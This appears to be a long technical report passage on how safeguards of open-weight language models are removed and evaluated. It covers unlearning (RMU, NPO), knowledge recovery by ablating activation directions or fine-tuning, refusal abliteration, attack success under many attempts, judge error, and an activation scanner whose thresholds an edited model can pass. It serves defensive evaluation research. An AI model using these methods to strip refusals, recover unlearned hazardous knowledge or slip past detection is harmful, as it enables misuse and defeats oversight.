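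The attacker in the Wikipedia experiment had no such head start, because the unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles. Those articles made up 3.7% of 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million. Recovery took 85 to 92 million tokens, roughly two thirds as much text as the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues set a different kind of threshold, since a model can't answer a question about a particular virus just by imitating the style of a virology paper.

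The choice of field probably matters too. Medicine overlaps with much ordinary text, so a filtered model still learns some of it, whereas few documents contain the details of weapons-related biology. Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Larger filtered models recovered slightly faster in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, but the largest model of all, which O'Brien and colleagues tested, was the hardest to retrain. The attacks may also have differed in strength, since Glarou and Jaggi used whichever training settings recovered each model fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues report results at a single learning rate.

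A figure such as "300 million tokens" therefore means little without its threshold. Comparisons within one study are safer but still need care. RMU does far worse than filtering in the Wikipedia experiment and slightly better in the medical one. The results differ because Shilov and colleagues used RMU instead of filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered.

### Unlearning: removing knowledge afterwards

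Pretraining a model again is expensive, so many developers would rather remove knowledge from the model they have. *Unlearning* is the general name for this. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is the best-known method for dangerous subjects. It fine-tunes the model with a loss that has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

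Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer, **u** is a random direction fixed in advance, and *c* is a large number. On text about the unwanted subject, the loss pushes the activations towards the meaningless vector *c***u**. On other text, it keeps them close to those of the original model, $\theta_0$. α sets the balance between these two goals. The resulting model writes gibberish when asked about the subject, and its score on WMDP-Bio falls almost to chance.

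That score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. Suppose a group of neurons adds 5 points to the score of a correct answer. Unlearning could reduce the 5 to 0, or it could leave the 5 unchanged and train other neurons to contribute −5. The model's answers would look the same either way, but in the second case anything that disrupted the suppressing neurons would bring the correct answer back.

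In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for such suppression in small models that had unlearned facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's contribution to a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. For most unlearning methods, the negative contributions grew much more than the positive ones shrank. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts, a Llama 3.2 model unlearned with RMU answered 52.6% of the others correctly, up from none. When they modified a different unlearning method, gradient difference, to penalize new negative contributions, the share regained in the same test fell from 48.1% to 14.8%.

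*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* gives a harmless example of the same distinction. Suppressing one French-specific feature in Gemma 3's activations stopped the model from writing French but not from understanding it.

When a model recovers unlearned knowledge through retraining, the retraining may have taught it the answers again. Feng, Xu and colleagues raise this objection in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* against some of the tests behind the claim that unlearning is shallow. It applies to experiments like those in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, where Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reversed unlearning with public medical articles. The objection is much weaker when the retraining data are unrelated to the unlearned subject. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that fine-tuning an RMU version of Llama 3 8B on school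 mathematics problems raised its WMDP-Bio score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%. Mathematics problems don't teach virology, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

### Whether activation-based edits bring the knowledge back

If unlearning hides knowledge behind a signal in the activations, an attacker may be able to remove that signal much as directional ablation removes refusal. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, tried this soon after RMU appeared. They compared an unlearned model's activations with the original's to find one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, then removed them. The model became coherent again on both subjects and regained about 71% of its lost biology score and 45% of its lost cybersecurity score. They concluded that RMU mostly adds junk to the activations, but that some of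 the damage goes deeper.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues then recovered nearly all the unlearned knowledge with a more thorough edit in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They compared RMU with NPO, an unlearning method that trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely, and with DPO, which they used for ordinary refusal training. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

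| Method | After treatment | After removing directions | After fine-tuning on ten harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 50.7% | 57.0% |

By this measure RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training. NPO was the hardest to reverse, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, and removing its directions lowered it by several more. On cybersecurity, the edit raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 41.6%, almost the original 42.6%, while the same edit destroyed the NPO model's general abilities.

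These results defeat unlearning, in the sense used earlier, if the developer claims that the knowledge is gone. The strongest versions of the edit compare the unlearned model with the original, which a developer might never release. Łucki and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't need the original, although it works less well. Comparing the two models has since become a common test, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) includes it among the recovery attacks on newer variants of RMU.

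More recent tests by the researcher who ran the mathematics experiment gave mixed results across six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. The researcher found a clean refusal direction in only one. Removing it cut refusals from 98% to 0% but restored no measurable biology knowledge, which is direct evidence that removing refusal is different from restoring knowledge. Removing an *unlearning* direction recovered 57% to 64% of the lost score in three models and 19% in a fourth, with no confirmed recovery in the other two.

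Those percentages probably overstate what an attacker would gain. The researcher read a sample of the answers that changed in the two RMU-type models, and the model's explanation supported the correct answer in only 40% to 47% of them. One of the models with a large recovery wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so a high multiple-choice score from it is of little use.

Other methods have failed more completely. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* describes an attack on the LUNAR method that brought back every forgotten answer in the test by removing a single direction, though the attacker had the original weights. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 91.4% cut in compliance with hazardous requests on one small Qwen model. However, the model's score on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, and the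 paper acknowledges that the method mainly teaches refusal. Developers should therefore assume that an unlearned model may still contain the knowledge, and test it with edits that target the unlearning as well as edits that target refusal.

### Safety pretraining and abliteration

Some developers use pretraining to shape how a model responds to harm in general. *Safety pretraining* filters out unsafe text, rewrites some of it as educational or cautionary material, tags harmful content, and includes examples of refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the resulting refusals survive directional ablation. The study used versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with different combinations of these methods, and gave each one 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the edit.

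Before the edit, the version with filtering and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other, but afterwards it complied with many of them. Refusal rates fell less in versions that added tags or refusals, and barely changed in the version that combined all of these methods. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining the methods spreads the signs of harm across many features, so removing one direction has little effect.

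However, the attack may have been weak. It had no effect on a Qwen3 model, whereas Muhamed and colleagues' standard ablation made an undefended Qwen3 8B comply with 90.7% of harmful requests. This could be because Agnihotri and colleagues' method, as described, subtracts each list's own average from its activations before finding the main direction of variation. That removes the difference between the two averages, which is normally used as the refusal direction. The full recipe's resistance is therefore promising but needs to be tested against the standard edit.

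The study also measures refusal rather than knowledge, and filtering seems to affect the two differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from the same safety-pretraining project, one of them trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune toward harm, and it was easier to mislead with a series of examples in the prompt. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents. A tendency to be toxic, or to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on such facts, so a model can acquire it from almost any data.

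### What an ignorant model can still do

A model that doesn't know a subject can still use information about it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breakers made the models worse at using the abstract, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract defeated every defence tested, including filtering and circuit breakers together.

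O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness matters less if the attacker could have understood the paper without help. It is more serious if the model can explain, combine or apply material that the attacker has found but can't follow. The same property can be useful on a hosted service, where the provider could give trusted biologists a model connected to a restricted library and give everyone else the model alone. SGTM offers something similar, because the developer has a version of the model with the dangerous knowledge before deleting the reserved weights and a version without it afterwards.

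Larger models may also need less text to learn a subject, so the few dangerous documents a filter misses could matter more. No published test of filtering goes beyond 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none has explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. A developer also has to decide on filtering before pretraining starts.

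Many harms, such as threats and convincing fraudulent emails, require only ordinary fluency, which no filter can remove from a useful model. Knowledge of computer security is also hard to remove, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it. The configurations of orthogonal boundary unlearning that substantially lowered cybersecurity scores also lowered general knowledge scores. A developer who wants a model to write and review secure code has to leave most of its security knowledge in and rely on refusals or on controls outside the model to limit how people use it.

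## Running the test and reading the result

A developer has to test a safeguard on the particular model it is meant to protect, because results often don't carry over from one model to another. The results also depend heavily on the design of the test. In experiments by Kuo and colleagues, the same kind of weight edit against the same SEAM model succeeded on 4% to 73% of harmful requests, depending on how many tries the attacker had and how the attacker used them.

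### The order of a sound test

An evaluator should begin by writing down the threat model, including what would count as failure. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares this to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer might make an equally specific claim that someone with a model's weights, one graphics processor and a day, but no harmful examples, cannot make the model comply with more than 20% of harmful requests. Choosing the 20% threshold before the test keeps anyone from adjusting it to fit the result.

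The next step is to measure the undefended model. A full comparison measures both the undefended and the defended model before and after the same attack. If the attack barely works on the undefended model, its failure against the defended one is little evidence that the defense works. If the defended model already refuses more requests before the attack, part of the gap afterwards may come from that earlier difference.

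The attacks should include at least one data-free edit and one fine-tuning attack, since a model that resists one can still fail against the other. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires, and Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try such methods first. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public disclosures did not suggest that developers of open-weight models were comprehensively evaluating what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

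The testers should also know how the defence works and have time to use that knowledge. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model defended with TAR was unstable in the first few steps, which seemed to explain much of its resistance. An attack they designed around this weakness consistently recovered most of the model's biosecurity knowledge. For defences built around the refusal direction, Young recommends adding an attack that finds its weight changes by optimisation, without estimating a direction.

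An attack should count only if the attacked model still works reasonably well. When Hossain and colleagues let the MMLU-Pro score fall by up to a fifth instead of a tenth, attacks produced more harmful models, especially from two small Qwen3 models, so reporting results at more than one limit is useful. MMLU-Pro was a fair stand-in for other abilities. When that score fell by at least a tenth, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases.

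However, their test had only 560 questions. If a model gets 45% of them right, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, nearly as large as the 4.5-point loss that a limit of a tenth allows. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces the noise, but a formal assessment should use a longer test. It should also compare the attacked model with the undefended original. Otherwise, if the defence has already ruined the model, the attacker has a very low standard to meet.

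Finally, the evaluator has to score the attack on requests that nobody used to tune it or train the defence. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that 75.3% of the items in RepNoise's test set also appeared in the data for training the defence and carrying out the attack. With that much overlap, the result may not apply to new requests. Tuning results can also be unreliable. In Young's experiments, the editing method that did best on the tuning requests also did best on new ones in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

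### How small changes reverse a claim

Qi, Wei and colleagues tested RepNoise and TAR using the developers' released models and, at first, the developers' code. The RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 subjected to the same attack.

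The results for TAR were similar. Its developers had reported that two particular fine-tuning attacks completely failed to restore biosecurity knowledge, while a third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, each of the three attacks raised accuracy above 60%, close to the original model's score, at least once in five tries. The developers' figures all fell within the range of the new results, so the developers probably reported what they saw. But an attacker who fails once can run the attack again, so a claim about security has to be based on the run in which the safeguard performed worst.

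The form of the question could change the result even without an attack. Qi, Wei and colleagues put biosecurity questions to the first released version of TAR in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o identify its chosen answers. Accuracy rose from roughly 25%, the level of guessing, to over 45%, so the standard test had failed to detect knowledge the model still had. A second version of TAR fixed this problem but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

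Averages can hide a failure too. By Qi, Wei and colleagues' count, TAR's developers averaged their biosecurity results over 28 attacks, only two of which used low-rank fine-tuning, the method that worked best. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 30% accuracy and two raise it to 65%. The average is

$$\frac{26 \times 30 + 2 \times 65}{28} = 32.5$$

which looks like a successful defence. An attacker would use one of the two that work. Adding more variants of the failed attacks would improve the average without making the model any safer.

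A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still prevent an honest user from removing refusals by accident. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers claim only this narrower protection when that is all their tests support.

### What the attempt budget changes

An attacker can make many versions of a weight edit, so a success rate means little without the number of versions and the way the attacker chose among them. Suppose someone makes *N* edited copies of a model and tries *n* requests on each. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if copy *j* gives a harmful answer to request *i*, and 0 otherwise. The same results then yield three different success rates:

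$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{ij}}_{\text{one random copy}} \;\leq\; \underbrace{\max_{j}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_{ij}}_{\text{best single copy}} \;\leq\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, s_{ij}}_{\text{best copy for each request}}$$

Kuo and colleagues measured the first and last of these for 96 edits of Llama 3.1 8B. They estimated the second by choosing edits using a validation set, a separate set of requests used only for tuning. The figures are percentages of harmful requests.

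| Defence and test set | One random edit | One chosen edit | Five chosen edits | Best of 96 for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 4 | 58 | 69 | 73 |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 4 | 84 | 95 | 96 |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 5 | 8 | 90 | 93 |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5 | 6 | 14 | 26 |

For SEAM on BeaverTails, the 4% applies to an attacker who makes one random edit and never checks whether it worked. Few attackers would do this, so the figure mostly measures how many possible edits are useless.

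The 58% is the success rate for someone who tries the edits on practice requests and keeps the best edit. That person can share the edited model, and everyone who downloads it gets the same success rate without further work, so the 58% is usually the most relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to publish weights.

The 73% applies to an attacker who keeps all 96 copies, puts each request to every copy and can pick out a harmful answer if there is one. It is the right figure for a developer worried about a determined attacker with a single important request. Recognising a good answer is easy when the request is for a threatening letter, but much harder when it is a technical question that the attacker couldn't have answered alone.

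The gap between the last two rates shows how much an attacker gains by using different edits for different requests. With four edits and four requests, the three rates would be 25%, 100% and 100% if one edit worked on every request and the others on none. They would be 25%, 25% and 100% if each edit worked on a different request. SEAM on BeaverTails is closer to the first pattern, since one well-chosen edit works on most of the requests that any edit works on. TAR is closer to the second. Its chosen edit succeeds on only 6% of requests, and the full search reaches 26% by combining edits that work on different ones. An attacker could still get some harmful answers from TAR models, but would have trouble producing one edited copy worth sharing.

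The HarmBench row shows the risk of testing too few edits. The edit that ranked first on the validation set succeeded on only 8% of the test requests, but five chosen edits together reached 90%. An evaluator who had stopped at one edit would have reported that SEAM was working well. Kuo and colleagues don't explain the jump.

### Judges and their errors

All of these rates depend on the judge. The simplest judge looks for phrases such as "I cannot". Others are language models, some trained for the task. *SORRY-Bench* (Tinghao Xie and colleagues, 2025), which Young cites, compared several kinds of judge with human labels. Agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard, a model that labels refusals and harmful content, and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges.

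Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two graders agree on 90% of answers and each labels half the answers as refusals, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. Kappa falls to 0.44 if each labels 90% as refusals, because chance agreement rises to 82%. Kappa values are therefore hard to compare between a model that refuses about half the time and one that nearly always refuses.

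A judge that works on ordinary models may also do worse on edited ones. In Young's experiments, the kappa between keyword matching and WildGuard was 0.73 for the original models and 0.40 for the edited ones in the main comparison. Edited models often comply and then add a disclaimer near the end, which a keyword list counts as a refusal. On whole answers, keyword matching gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's. When keyword matching was applied only to the beginning of each answer, the two rates agreed on average but still differed by 7 points on a typical model, in either direction. WildGuard and a second language-model judge agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.82, but they may make the same mistakes, and nobody had checked WildGuard against human labels on edited models.

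Judges also measure different things. In the main comparison, a separate classifier labeled only 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. The rest might have been evasive, incomplete or harmless, so an evaluator who reports "100% minus the refusal rate" as an attack success rate will overstate it.

Errors distort low and high rates in opposite directions. If a judge catches a share *t* of truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, a true rate *p* becomes a measured rate *m*:

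$$m = t\,p + f\,(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{m - f}{t - f}$$

With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, a measured rate of 12% corresponds to a true rate of 2.5%, and a measured rate of 82% corresponds to a true rate of 90%. This judge therefore makes a strong defence look weaker than it is and a weak one look stronger.

Allowing more attempts per request raises the chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 96 refusals is $1 - 0.99^{96}$, or about 62%. In practice, the chance is lower because answers to the same request resemble one another, so the judge's errors are not independent. A simple control is to have the unattacked model also answer each request 96 times, with some randomness in its wording, and count how many requests the judge flags.

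The best way to check a judge is to have people read some of the answers. Young suggests a random sample of 100 answers on which two judges disagree, plus 50 on which they agree. If a judge is wrong in about 10% of the disagreements, a sample of 100 is enough to estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points. Reading the 50 agreements helps check whether the judges agree because they make the same mistakes.

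### Willing answers and correct ones

Even a perfect judge of compliance doesn't measure whether an answer would help anyone. The chance that a request produces a useful answer is the chance that the model complies multiplied by the chance that a compliant answer is correct:

$$P(\text{useful}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{complies})$$

Directional ablation raises the first factor, and it may leave the second unchanged or lower it.

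In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) measured the two factors separately in three Qwen 2.5 coding models. They gave each model safe Python programs and asked it to insert a specific, common database vulnerability. Vulnerable programs like these could help train software that detects flaws. Three automated checkers examined the results, and two of the researchers reviewed every program that any checker flagged.

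| Model size | Refusals before the edit | Success after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion parameters | 73% on one set of programs, 5% on another | 89–90% |
| 14 billion parameters | 100% | 88–97% |

After the edit, all three models refused almost nothing, so a test of compliance alone would have rated them equally dangerous. But the smallest model failed more often than it succeeded. It had rarely refused even before the edit, so its problem was lack of skill. The largest model refused every request before the edit and completed nearly all of them afterward, so refusal had been the only thing preventing misuse. The task was easy because the prompt specified the change to make. Harder tasks might also separate the two larger models.

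David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, measured willingness and skill on different prompts. They removed a refusal direction from small models' activations at run time. Compliance with out-of-scope misuse requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47, but the average score on authorised security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

The small gain on security tasks doesn't show that the edit would be of little use to a criminal, because the tasks were defensive. The misuse requests were a separate set of only ten prompts, and David and Gervais didn't score the answers for correctness. If the averages cover the three Qwen models in the main experiment, the edit raised the number of requests answered from about 3 in 30 to 14. The models had at most three billion parameters, and removing refusals might uncover more hidden ability in stronger ones. Low-rank fine-tuning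 on security tasks improved performance on them more than removing refusals did, raising the security score to 0.87 while misuse compliance stayed at 0.13.

An evaluator can measure how much an attack damages a model's accuracy without asking anything dangerous. One way is to train a copy of the model to refuse questions on a harmless subject with known answers, attack that copy, and compare its accuracy with the original's. In one such study, cited by Young, jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%. A drop that large would mean that most of the apparently successful answers were wrong.

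### Whether newer models resist better

If better safety training is gradually solving the problem, newer models should refuse more than older ones after the same kinds of edits. Young compared an older and a newer model in each of five pairs, using the same editing methods and the same limits on the search for the best edit. WildGuard then classified the answers to 972 held-out harmful requests. The table gives the change in refusal rate from the older model to the newer one, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

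| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After direction-based edits (average) | After an optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

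Tested with direction-based edits, the OLMo pair alone would suggest that newer models are much harder to strip of their refusals, while the Mistral pair alone would suggest that nothing has changed. The newer Mistral model refused 17.9 points more than the older one before the edits, but that difference disappeared afterwards. In the larger Qwen pair, the 10.7-point difference after direction-based edits is smaller than the difference before them, so it isn't evidence of greater resistance.

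Testing only one method can mislead as much as testing only one pair. Gemma 4 refused 89.3% of requests before the simplest edit and 90.1% after it, but the optimisation-based edit reduced the model's refusal rate to 0.6%. An evaluator who had tried only the simplest edit would have called Gemma 4 extremely resistant.

The result also depends on which requests are used. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 requests, all about malicious code, and the rest came from public test sets. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on the code requests, but 6.8 points lower on the public ones. The small overall increase in the table combines these two opposite results.

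Luck also plays a large part, because the search for the best edit involves random choices. When Young repeated the search on the two small Qwen models, the refusal rate changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point increase in the last row of the table fell to zero. Young estimates the standard deviation σ of a single run at 9.2 points. A difference between two models with one run each has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so it clearly exceeds the noise only if it is larger than about

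$$2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 2\sqrt{2} \times 9.2 \approx 26 \text{ points}$$

The margin of error from using 972 requests is only about 3 points, so adding more requests would barely help, but repeating the search would help a lot. A second run is practical because a typical search on models of 22 to 32 billion parameters took 18 minutes on one processor for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for the optimisation-based one. Young had only one run for each of the larger models and took the noise estimate from the small ones. With that estimate, the OLMo increase after direction-based edits was the only effect in the table that exceeded the noise under both statistical models Young tried.

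A better attack might remove the refusals that remained in these tests. Young also tested eight edited models published by other people, and four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same model. One published version of Qwen 3.8 27B refused 1.4% of requests, while Young's refused 14.0%. The newer models also differ from the older ones in architecture, size and training data, so something other than better safety training could explain even the OLMo result.

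### An invented assessment

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model with a new defence. The developer claims that someone with the weights, one processor and a day, but no harmful examples, cannot make the model comply with more than 20% of harmful requests while preserving at least 90% of its general ability. An evaluator takes 500 held-out requests from three sources, runs every attack three times and reports the worst run. All the numbers in this example are made up.

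| Measurement | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with no attack | 5% | 3% |
| One random data-free edit | 22% | 4% |
| Standard data-free edit, chosen on practice requests | 87% | 14% |
| Data-free edit adapted to the defence, chosen the same way | 88% | 61% |
| Best of 50 adapted edits for each request | 96% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 91% | 79% |
| General ability before any attack | 62 | 60 |
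| General ability after the chosen adapted edit | 61 | 56 |

The standard edit works on the undefended model, so it is a meaningful test, and the defended model passes it with 14%. But the adapted edit reaches 61%. It uses no harmful examples, took less than a day to find, and leaves the model with a score of 56, over 90% of either model's original score. Another edit reached 74% but cut the score to 43, so the evaluator excludes it.

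The evaluator then checks the judge, which marked 305 of the 500 answers after the adapted edit as harmful. People read 100 of those and confirm 88. They also read 100 of the other 195 and find that 6 are harmful. The corrected estimate is

$$\frac{305 \times 0.88 + 195 \times 0.06}{500} \approx 0.56$$

Even if this estimate were ten points too high, the rate would be more than twice the limit of 20%.

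To measure skill, the evaluator gives the edited models 100 programming tasks that the original model refuses and whose solutions a program can check. After editing, the undefended model completes 58 correctly and the defended model completes 52. The defence therefore leaves an attacker with a model almost as useful as the undefended one.

The adapted edit defeats the safeguard, because it stays within the limits of the developer's claim. Fine-tuning only bypasses it, because the claim excluded attackers with harmful examples. The evaluator still reports the 79%, since anyone who downloads the weights can try fine-tuning. The developer can accurately say that the defence reduces the success of the standard edit from 87% to 14%. But whoever decides whether to publish the model should assume that people will soon have a version that answers most harmful requests and has lost little of its ability.

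## Protection after the weights are released

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer enforce any safeguard that a weight edit can remove. Platforms can still decide which edited models to distribute, companies can check the models they download, and hosts can restrict the models they run. The developer's best opportunity to protect the model is before release, when it can still decide not to publish the weights.

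### How common edited models are

In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). A 2025 survey by Benjamin Sokhansanj found 8,608 such repositories (cited in Messenger, 2026, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*). The modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals. The two counts probably used different criteria, so they don't show a decline. Neither count measures how many people use the models, and one edited model may appear in several repositories in different file formats.

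Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, ConductAtlas' independent record of the policy. The penalties ConductAtlas lists include removing content and closing accounts.

It is unclear how these bans apply to a model without refusals. The first ban depends on what the content is for, and a general-purpose model that answers everything will help with both malware and homework. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed one edited model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still online, and Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed only that one.

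Removing edited models from hosting platforms does little to stop a skilled attacker, who can make the edit at home for a few dollars. It does more to stop people who can run a model but don't know how to edit one. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that there is a difference between criminals removing safeguards themselves and a platform distributing the results on a mass scale.

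Copies of a model also survive its removal from a platform. 404 Media reported that when Civitai banned AI models that imitate real people in 2025, its users organised to save them and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Tracing copies is difficult too. Casper and colleagues estimate that current methods would need millions of pairwise comparisons to work out which models on Hugging Face descend from which. Ordinary changes to a model, such as fine-tuning or rounding its weights, can make its watermarks undetectable.

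### Detecting an edit from activations

Labels don't help when an uploader leaves them off. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built a scanner that looks for signs of editing in a model's activations. It uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts. In each pair, one prompt is harmful and the other is a harmless request with similar wording. The scanner computes the difference between the average activations, as an attacker would to find a refusal direction, and then measures how far apart the two groups lie along it:

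$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{s}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts along the direction, and *s* is the typical spread within each group. If the averages are 9 and 1 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4. The scanner passes a model with a separation above 3.5, gives a warning between 2 and 3.5, and treats a separation below 2 as a sign that the model has no safety training.

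A second check compares the model with a trusted copy of the original. The model fails if its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 or less with the original's, or if the separation has changed by 20% or more. Messenger distinguishes four signatures:

| What happened to the model | Separation | Direction compared with the original | Compliance with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never had safety training, or retraining removed it | 0.5 to 1.4 | Very different or absent | 75–95% |
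| Standard weight edit, on Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3, down from 5.7 | Similarity as low as 0.30 | 93% |
| A different weight edit, on Gemma 2 9B | 4.5, down from 4.7 | Average similarity 0.84 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning that removed refusals, on Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5, down from 5.7 | Nearly unchanged | 97% |

The compliance figures are rough. They come from keyword matching on 20 prompts, and even the unedited Llama model scores 57% by this method.

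The first check flags the first two kinds of model and misses the others. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can lose its refusals and still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The scanner computes a new direction for each model it tests, so it may find a wide separation that no longer affects refusal.

Messenger reports that the second check catches the Gemma edit, but the result depends on which layers the check examines. At the layer where the original Gemma model shows the widest separation, the similarity is 0.83 and the separation has changed by about 15%, so the edited model would pass. Similarity drops to 0.70 at some other layers. A stricter rule could fail a model for a low value at any layer, but someone would first have to measure how often it wrongly fails models with harmless fine-tuning. Neither check catches the fine-tuned model in the last row at any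 layer.

To estimate accuracy, Messenger set the thresholds using 13 of the 14 models, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for each model. The scanner put 10 of the 14 (71%) in the right category, but with so few models, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 92%. Only two of the 14 had weight edits, and the scanner flagged one of them. It also flagged an official release, Mistral 7B Instruct, which had a separation of 1.4 and complied with 95% of the harmful prompts. A flag can therefore be a useful warning about a model's behaviour without being evidence of tampering.

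The scanner takes 10 to 40 seconds per model. At 40 seconds each, one processor could check 6,500 models in about three days, not counting downloads. Models larger than the nine-billion-parameter ones in the study would take longer. A platform could use the scanner to sort unlabelled uploads, and a company could use it to check a model it got from a third party. Messenger recommends testing the behaviour of every model that passes.

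The scanner can keep people from using an edited model by mistake, but it can't protect others from someone who chose one to avoid refusals, because that person has no reason to run it.

### What a host can still control

A host is any company that runs a model on its own machines for other people. It can use controls that a weight edit doesn't affect, because they are separate from the model.

| Control | Whom it can stop | Whom it misses |
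|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | People who use the model through that host | People who run their own copy or choose a host without filters |
| Customer checks | Anonymous or untrusted customers | Approved customers who misuse the model, and people with their own copy |
| Monitoring of accounts | Customers whose misuse becomes visible over time | People with their own copy, who leave no records with the host |
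| Security for unreleased weights | Outsiders and employees who try to copy the files | Everyone, once the developer publishes the weights |

Filters can be strict. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it redirected requests about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for ways around the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many kinds of request. They may still have found narrower ones, and the testing was part of Anthropic's own programme.

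Hosts can filter open-weight models too. A model with 320 billion parameters takes up about 640 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far more memory than a home computer has. Many people who want to use such a model therefore have to rent access, and the host can filter their use. But they can switch to a less careful host, and as good models get smaller, more people can run them at home without a filter.

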